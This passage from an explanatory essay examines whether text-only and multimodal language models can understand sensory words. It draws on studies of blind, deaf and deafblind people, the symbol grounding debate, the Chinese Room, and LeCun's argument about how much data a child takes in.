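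The researchers also ran a stricter test. Half of the 60 objects were meant to be colourful, so people who know only which half will agree fairly well overall. To remove this advantage, the researchers subtracted the estimate for the plainer object in each pair from the estimate for the more colourful one. For example, someone who gives a fairy-tale book nine colours and a manual three has a difference score of six. Comparing these scores tests whether two groups agree about how much more colourful one object is than its partner.

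| Who was compared | Correlation across all 60 objects | Correlation of difference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the first averages the results of individuals and the second compares group averages. In the second column, the blind participants' scores overlapped with both the sighted participants' and GPT-4's, but GPT-4's overlapped little with the sighted participants'. This can happen if the blind group shares one thing with sighted people and another with GPT-4. Perhaps the blind participants know from daily life why people like some things to be colourful, as sighted people do, but, like GPT-4, can't check their guesses against a memory of seeing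 the object.

Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness in partly different ways. The difference scores suggest this but don't establish it, because they cover only 30 pairs. A rough calculation puts the true correlation between GPT-4 and sighted people between about −0.15 and 0.55, so the two may agree more than the measured 0.23 suggests. The comparison across all 60 objects also favours people, because averaging 40 people's estimates removes much of the random variation, and the paper mentions no averaging over repeated runs of GPT-4.

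But some of GPT-4's answers were very unlike people's. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its average, while sighted participants put the tape slightly below their average and blind participants put it slightly above theirs.

### What GPT-4 learned from

GPT-4 may have learned from images, which makes this experiment less clear evidence about language. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used, gpt-4-0613, as "trained exclusively on text". But Marjieh and colleagues say that GPT-4 learned from both text and images, and Xu and colleagues treat its training on images as a likely reason for its better scores. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss found that GPT-4's ratings of how colours go with concepts correlate strongly with people's, and they group it with "large-language/language-vision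 models". Chalmers mentions a text version and a multimodal version, which also processes images.

Some of this disagreement may come from confusing the input a model receives in an experiment with the data it was trained on. A model that accepts only text could still have been trained on pictures. OpenAI has disclosed too little to settle whether this happened. Xu and colleagues complain that, apart from the added training on images, little is publicly known about how GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5. The researchers' description of a model as "text-only" is therefore unconfirmed.

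The evidence that language models can learn about the senses from text doesn't depend on GPT-4. The word vectors were trained on text alone, and so, as far as researchers know, were GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the study of sensory judgements, these older models' judgements correlated with people's at above 0.6 for pitch, loudness and colour. The uncertainty about GPT-4's training matters more for the colourfulness experiment, which used only GPT-4.

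### Whether images help with questions in words

If text leaves gaps in a model's knowledge of the visible world, training on images might fill them. In the published version of his 2023 lecture, Chalmers noted that GPT-4 had performed about equally well with and without images on law exams and other standardised tests. He thought we should expect this from a powerful enough model if the text contains the same information as the images. Similarly, if Mary could reason perfectly, she might be able to answer every question about red before leaving her black-and-white room, even though seeing red would still be a new experience for her.

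Law exams include few questions about how things look, so they are a poor test of whether images help. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight, but Marjieh and colleagues found that it improved no more on colour than on pitch or taste. GPT-4's ratings also matched people's slightly less well when Marjieh and colleagues showed it colours than when they gave it colour codes (0.77 against 0.84). The two models differ in many ways besides images, so we can't tell from either study what the images contributed.

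A better method is to compare a text-only model with a multimodal one built from it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, as part of a study of 30 models. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, sound, touch, taste and smell. One question is which of four fruits has the roughest skin, and another is whether people's elbows are higher than their hips when their hands are behind their back. The questions contained no pictures, so both kinds of model could answer them.

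| Text-only model | Correct answers | Multimodal model built from it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | LLaVA1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.89% |

The multimodal model did better in every pair, but by only 2.32 percentage points on average. Some of that difference could come from further training in answering questions rather than from the images. People answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69 per cent correctly. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the comparisons within pairs are now more useful than the gap between models and people.

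Yang and colleagues also tested the models' word vectors by checking whether a word like "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". On this test, the multimodal models did about as well as their text-only counterparts, or worse. BERT, an early text-only model, had the best overall score, 72 per cent, but CLIP, a multimodal model, did best on visual words, with 75 per cent. Learning from images may therefore help some models with visual words, even if it doesn't help overall.

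Nearly all the models were weaker on visual questions than on the others, particularly questions that required imagining a shape being turned or folded. Most people would answer these by picturing the shape. Written descriptions rarely go through every step of folding a rectangle, so text is more likely to leave this out than to leave out that a pineapple is rough. But adding images did not eliminate the weakness. The multimodal models had mostly learned to connect pictures with words, which is different from learning to solve a problem by picturing it.

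Another reason images may add little is that text may already be enough to predict most of the training data, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) suggest in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. They review evidence that models which process both images and text often answer without using the image. In their own experiments with robot-control models, they added a visual marker identifying the task to every training picture, but the model never learned to use it, because the written instructions already specified the task.

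These comparisons suggest that adding images need not greatly improve what a model can say about the senses. They don't show that images add nothing, because verbal questions test only what a model can express in words. For example, a multimodal model can find a ripe tomato in a photograph, which a text-only model can't do without a description of the photograph.

### Matching people's answers

A model that gives the same ratings as people may have reached them in a different way. Someone rating how strongly she experiences a flower by smell can remember smelling one, while a text-only model can only predict what people would report. In the colourfulness experiment, GPT-4 justified its answer about instruction manuals by writing "Most I've seen usually have a base color". It presumably learned to give reasons this way from people who had seen manuals, so its explanation is poor evidence of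 how it arrived at the number.

Knowing what colour something is also differs from knowing why it is that colour. GPT-4 describes aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink, while only half of the blind adults in an earlier study said that bananas are yellow. Hauptman and colleagues point out that a large model can store a vast number of such facts, so it might match people's judgements without reasoning about what an object's makers want. Smaller models sometimes output "green" for bananas, apparently because people mention the colour more often when it is unusual. Invented objects, like those that Kim and colleagues described to blind and sighted adults, would be a better test of whether a model can reason about colour, because they couldn't have appeared in its training text.

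All these models also learned from people who could see, hear and touch. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites Utsumi's view that the statistics of language already reflect direct experience of the world. Chalmers similarly says that even a model that receives only text has an indirect sort of sensory grounding, or connection to the world through the senses.

Text-only models get their structural knowledge of colour and sound from the writing of people who can see and hear, much as people born blind learn about colour from sighted speakers. Marjieh and colleagues imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text. The explorers might work out from the archive which colours the inhabitants found alike, even colours invisible to human eyes, but only because the writers had been able to see them.

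## From blind and deaf people to systems without sensors

Many researchers deny that text-only models understand what they write, because nothing connects the models' words to the things those words are about. Others answer that people born blind understand a great deal about things they have never seen. Those who deny it usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Understanding requires sensory grounding, a connection through the senses between words and what they are about.
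2. Text-only models have no sensory grounding.
3. Therefore, text-only models do not understand.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Studies of blind and deaf people bear only on the claim that understanding requires sensory grounding. Whether a particular model lacks such grounding depends on how engineers built it and on what counts as a sense.

### What the critics require

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could come to mean anything. As Xie and Alanwar recount, he compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more characters the learner can't read. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from the senses. He didn't think every word needs its own experience, since someone who knows what horses and stripes look like can learn what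 a zebra is from a description.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Chalmers quotes their claim that such a system "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world". Bender and Koller also argued that meaning depends on what a speaker intends to communicate, and a camera would not obviously give a system intentions.

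Merrill and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form. They showed that a program could learn to imitate meaning from text alone if the language were transparent enough, meaning roughly that each expression had the same value wherever it occurred. If an expression's value can change with context, as the value of "here" does, the task can become uncomputable, which means that no program could do it in every case. But people don't understand every possible sentence either, so a program with this limit could still do as well as they do.

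The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy (2023) require action as well as perception. They accept that word statistics roughly match people's judgements of which words are similar, but think words also express people's goals and beliefs. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun (2022) object that language models have no stable body and no lasting world to be aware of. LeCun, Lake and Browning defended the need for sensory grounding against Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan in a public debate at New York University in March 2023.

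A fixed camera might meet Harnad's requirement but not Lake and Murphy's, and it would not supply the body that Browning and LeCun find missing. A person born blind meets all their requirements because she perceives and acts, has a body, lives in a lasting world, and means something by what she says. So her understanding of "scarlet" or "sparkle" is not a counterexample to any of their views.

The research on blind people does count against the stricter view that people can understand a word only if they have perceived what it names, and Trott uses it this way in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. He also cites Lupyan and Winter's calculation that any five words of ordinary English have a 95 per cent chance of including one at least as abstract as "freedom". Defenders of grounding often reply that people understand abstract things through metaphors from perception,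 as when they speak of Christmas approaching. Trott finds this promising for time but doubts that it works for words like "fun" or "chance".

The critics can give up the stricter view and still hold that a thinker must have at least one sense. Cases of blindness and deafness can't refute this weaker view, but human cases can't establish it for machines either. Anyone who uses it to deny that a model understands needs a separate argument that every possible thinker must have a sense.

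### Helen Keller and the Chinese Room

Defenders of machine intelligence appealed to deafblind people long before language models existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. He also suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then teaching it. Such a machine might have no eyes or ears. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, Turing cited Helen Keller as evidence that education does not require the usual senses, as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other.

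Turing was right about that, but it is a modest claim. Anne Sullivan communicated with Keller through Keller's hands, and Keller used the same hands to feel the things Sullivan named. Keller's case shows that a pupil can learn without sight and hearing, but not that a pupil could learn from messages alone.

The best-known argument against Turing's test is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle imagines himself in a room, following a program for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. He matches the characters by shape and sends out appropriate replies, so the people outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word of it. Since a computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, Searle concludes that running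 a program can't produce real understanding.

One reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (Rapaport, 2007) supports this reply with a similar set-up that Hartley Rogers described in 1959. Rogers imagined a man in a box who receives a number, follows written instructions and passes out another number. Rogers described the computer as the whole set-up, not just the man. Another answer, called the robot reply, is to connect the room to cameras and other sensors. Searle responded that these would only send in more symbols.

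Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, thinks that Keller was in a kind of Chinese Room and got out. When Sullivan first spelled "doll" into her hand, Keller copied the finger movements without knowing that words existed. She learned several more words this way but confused the word for a mug with words for what was in it. Some weeks later, Sullivan spelled "water" into one of Keller's hands while the other was under running water at the well house, and Keller grasped that everything has a name.

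Rapaport's explanation of this scene runs roughly as follows:

1. The water itself never entered Keller's mind. It caused nerve signals, and so did the movements of Sullivan's fingers.
2. Her mind therefore contained representations of words and representations of things, both built from the same kind of signal.
3. At the well house she learned to tell these apart and to link a word to a thing.
4. Each link connected two items inside her mind. Rapaport calls relations among the items of a single system "syntax", so he concludes that syntax was enough for her to understand words.
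5. Computers can link internal items too, so they could come to understand language as she did.

The philosopher Jason Ford replied in 2010 that Keller was never in a Chinese Room. The man in Searle's room has no way to connect a character with an experience of what it stands for, whereas Keller could do so from the start, because she could hold the doll while she felt its name. Ford added that Rapaport's analysis is irrelevant to computers unless someone can build one whose sensors give it experiences that mean something before any program works on them.

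Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, answers that he had always meant the room to receive sights, touches and smells as well as Chinese characters. He doesn't think the man could learn everything about hamburgers only by reading about them. But he rejects Ford's requirement that experiences have meaning in advance. Searle holds that only a biological system can have such experiences, because only biology has the right causal powers. Rapaport objects that this explains nothing, because Searle identifies these powers only as the ones that produce understanding and the like.

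Ford seems to be right about Keller. Her understanding depended on feeling things, so her situation was quite unlike that of a man with only characters to work with. But Rapaport seems to be right about biology, because everything Keller felt reached her brain as nerve signals, and neither Ford nor Searle gives a good reason why signals from a machine's sensors could not do the same job. Rapaport's use of the word "syntax" is less helpful. A signal in Keller's brain carried information about water because water had caused it, so the water was still necessary even if the signal was internal.

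The disagreement between Searle and Rapaport hardly matters for text-only models, because neither thinks that words alone are enough. If Rapaport is right, a robot with a sense of touch might learn as Keller did, but his argument doesn't support the same conclusion for a system that has only ever received text. People now use the Chinese Room against such systems too. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) describes a dispute between those who infer that language models think because they believe the models have passed Turing's test, and those who reject this inference, as Searle would.

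Keller's case also gives the critics reason to be cautious, because reasoning close to the grounding argument led people to doubt a woman who plainly understood most of what she said. Justin Leiber, whom Rapaport quotes, notes that people who suspected she could not mean what she said were treating her as a sort of machine for processing symbols, although she was a witty professional writer with a human brain and body.

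### Referring to things through other people

Chalmers imagines a being with much less sensory contact with the world than Keller had. This "pure thinker/talker" is a pure thinker that can also take in and produce sentences. It receives them as digital input, or perhaps by a kind of telepathy, rather than by hearing or reading them as people do. From sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it could learn to use the name "Obama" and to think about the man himself, much as people who have only read about him do.

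This is possible because other people have already connected the name to Obama. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, somebody names a thing, and a chain of speakers passes the name on. Hilary Putnam observed that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" correctly, because experts in the community can tell them apart. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker/talker could acquire "water" in the same way. It could even rely on another speaker's use of "that". If someone pointed to a stranger and said "that person is hungry", the thinker/talker could think about the stranger too, though it couldn't have picked her out by itself.

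A pure thinker/talker would understand "red" only in part, like Mary before she leaves her black-and-white room. Chalmers argues that if such a being is possible, lacking senses other than language input does not rule out thinking or understanding. He doesn't claim that any language model is a pure thinker/talker.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly that actual language models can meet the conditions for referring to things without having a body. Anders Søgaard thinks a model could probably learn what words refer to from text alone, because word patterns are similar across languages and even across other kinds of data. But matching patterns may not determine what some words refer to, such as which colour on a perfectly regular colour circle is red. The model's connection to the people who wrote its text helps here, because most of those who wrote "red" had seen red things.

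Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if something produces them with certain kinds of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. They reject the reply that a model can defer to its community.

They are right that a causal chain is not enough. A printer that prints "elm" is connected to elm trees through the person who typed the word, but it doesn't refer to anything. A person who can't recognise an elm intends to use the word as other people do. Chalmers can assume that his thinker/talker has such intentions because he describes it as a thinker from the start. Nobody can assume this about a language model. However, this objection is about intentions rather than the senses. If models lack the right intentions, cameras might not help, and if they have those intentions,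 it is unclear why they would need cameras to refer.

*The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* raises a related objection. It distinguishes context, which includes the world people live in, from "co-text", the numerical relations a model computes between pieces of text. The distinction is useful, but co-text isn't independent of context, because people wrote the text in response to real situations.

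In 2026 Xie and Alanwar took a position between the critics and the defenders. They compare a language to a codebook that a community maintains. Each word is like the number of an entry, and the senses fill in the entries. A text-only model can learn how the entries relate to one another, but it has to infer their contents. Xie and Alanwar compare this with the way people born blind learn how animals look, which works least well for colour.

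Their evidence suggests that differences between people's entries often do little harm to communication. They cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed everyone shared their meaning. If people can talk about penguins while having such different ideas of them, a shared private experience can't be what makes the word meaningful. If a model with inferred entries understands anything at all, it may therefore understand many words partly, and some perhaps quite well.

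### Where the comparison with blind people fails

Trott says he isn't comparing blind people with language models, and he mentions an essay by Bender on why the comparison is bad. There are several good reasons to avoid it.

People born blind have other senses, so they can compare a flash they have never seen to a bang they have heard. A text-only model can connect "flash" with "bang" only through other words.

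Blind and deaf people also have bodies with needs. A blind child feels hunger and pain before she knows the words for them, which gives her reasons to care about food and to avoid a hot stove. Training adjusts a model until it predicts text well, but it is doubtful that this makes the model need or want anything. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the feminist critic Alison Adam both criticized earlier AI on the grounds that much human knowledge is knowing how to do things with a body. Chalmers accepts that text-only models lack such know-how, but notes that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt what these models have learned for controlling a body, with only brief further training. A model's knowledge of action may therefore be closer to practical knowledge than Dreyfus and Adam would have expected.

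Blind children learn by acting and finding out what happens. Kelli could hold up a toy when someone asked to see it, and learn from her mother's response whether she had done it correctly. A language model learns mostly from finished text, where it can't test a guess by picking something up. Kelli and her mother could also both touch the toy they were talking about. People can describe their surroundings to a text-only model, but they can't draw its attention to anything in the room.

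According to Xie and Alanwar, a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of twenty, while a large language model trains on roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many. This advantage may make up for some of what a model lacks, but makes it harder to tell whether the model worked out a correct answer or had read something close to it.

The most important difference is that we already know blind people have minds, without any colour experiment, because they make plans, tell jokes and look after their children. When a blind person explains why stop signs are bright, we can reasonably take her answer as a sign of understanding because she understands so much else. Whether a language model's answers express any understanding is still in dispute, so blind people's success is not evidence that models understand. The differences listed here don't show that models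 fail to understand either, unless a critic can explain why understanding requires a childhood or a sense of touch.

### How much data a child receives

LeCun has a further argument, about the amount of information that text contains. He says that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. The comparison is easy to reproduce with the estimates that Xie and Alanwar collect. A child who is awake for eleven hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, by the age of four. If the eyes send about ten million bits per second to the brain, and a byte is eight bits, the total is:

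10,000,000 × 57,600,000 / 8 = 72 trillion bytes

A model trained on ten trillion words of about six bytes each would receive 60 trillion bytes, slightly less than the child. The table extends the calculation to the other senses. The rates are rough estimates from the 1980s, and Xie and Alanwar say no modern total exists for touch.

| Sense | Bits per second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 10,000,000 | 72 trillion |
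| Touch | 1,000,000 | 7.2 trillion |
| Hearing | 100,000 | 0.72 trillion |
| Smell | 100,000 | 0.72 trillion |
| Taste | 1,000 | 0.007 trillion |

Blind children are an obvious problem for this argument. On these figures, a child born blind receives about 11 per cent as much data as a sighted child. If the amount of data mattered most, her mind should develop very differently or far more slowly. But in the largest study of blind toddlers' vocabulary, the average delay was about seven months, and some of the children were ahead of the average sighted child.

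LeCun could reply that nearly nine trillion bytes is still a lot of data, and that touch may teach a blind child much of what sight teaches other children about objects and space. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the original argument because it makes the amount of data less important than what the data are about.

The problem is even clearer with deaf children. Losing hearing removes less than one per cent of the total in the table, but it can cut a child off from nearly all language if nobody around her signs. That loss affects her understanding of false beliefs much more than we would expect from the number of bytes.

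Much of what the eyes send is also repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 75 million bytes by these estimates, but learns little from them. Repetition may still be useful, since a learner can discover how the world works by predicting what it will see next, but a count of bytes doesn't measure how much a child learns that way.

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that a model needs, so they must be getting help from something else, such as other experience, their own actions, or innate abilities. Since blind children learn from a comparably small amount of language, sight can't be the main source of that help.

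### Whether a camera is a sense

The best-known commercial language models in 2026, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, accept images as well as text, and Gemini also accepts sound. Some openly released models, such as DeepSeek's R1 (2025), handle only text. The grounding argument as stated applies to models like R1. Whether it also applies to the others depends on whether an image or a recording gives a model anything like sight or hearing.

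Chalmers finds no simple answer. If any input from outside counts as sensing, then both image files and text count, and even R1 has a sense. If a sense must represent things in a picture-like or analogue form, image files may not qualify, because a computer normally stores them as digits. If a sense must involve experience, the answer depends on whether these models are conscious, which nobody knows.

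Chalmers also imagines converting a photograph into a text file that contains the same information and giving it to a text-only model. A powerful enough model might handle both versions equally well and in much the same way. It would then be odd to say that a multimodal model sees the photograph and a text-only model doesn't. Perhaps neither has any sensory representation or experience, perhaps both can have them, or perhaps images play a different enough role in the multimodal model to make a difference. Chalmers leans slightly towards saying that both models could have something like a sense.

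A better test may be what a system does with its input. Searle once described computer vision as a process that ends by printing the sentence "There is a car coming toward me". Rapaport finds this strange, because such a system should get out of the way. It would probably represent the car as a growing shape and use that shape to steer. A live camera that guides a robot through traffic does some of what eyes do for a person. A photograph attached to a message is more like an illustration in a letter, since it gives the model information about some part of the world but not about where the model is or what it should do next.

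Having a camera also doesn't guarantee that a system uses it. Xie and Alanwar gave six models an image and a text that disagreed, and varied how reliable each was. An ideal observer would rely more on whichever was more reliable. The models shifted in the right direction, but only 11 to 82 per cent as far as they should have, and many of their answers copied the text. Xie and Alanwar also cite work in which models that accept sound answered questions about a speaker's voice from a transcript. A critic who demands sensory grounding could reasonably say that some multimodal models have only a little of it.

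Giving a model a camera would meet only some of the critics' demands, even if the model used it well. The camera could let the model connect the word "tomato" with tomatoes, as Harnad wanted, but it would not make the model hungry or give it anything to lose. Anyone who agrees with Damasio that the self begins with bodily feeling would consider a microphone or a camera largely irrelevant.

### From understanding to personality

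In his debate slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. He thinks current models may do the first without the second. He answers the question of whether they really understand with "mu", a Zen word for rejecting a question, because at some point the dispute becomes one about words.

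Personality is harder to treat as a question of definition, because how we should treat someone depends a great deal on whether they have lasting attachments and values. A model learned to write from people who were patient and fond of others, so it can write as if it were too. Its descriptions of its own character are therefore weak evidence that it has one.

The evidence for Laura Bridgman's personality was different because Mussey observed her character before she had learned any language that could have taught her how to describe herself. For both Bridgman and Kim, who has never felt touch or pain, observers first had good evidence of a personality and could then conclude that the missing senses had not prevented it.

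If personality doesn't require sight, hearing or touch, then a machine's lack of them is not enough to show that it has no personality. But rocks and pocket calculators lack these senses too, and Bridgman's case doesn't make them any more likely to have personalities. Somebody who thinks a language model has a personality would need evidence about the model itself, such as preferences that last from one conversation to the next and still guide what it does when nobody has asked it to play a part. A consistent writing style would not be enough, because a novelist can keep up a character's style for hundreds of pages without the character existing.
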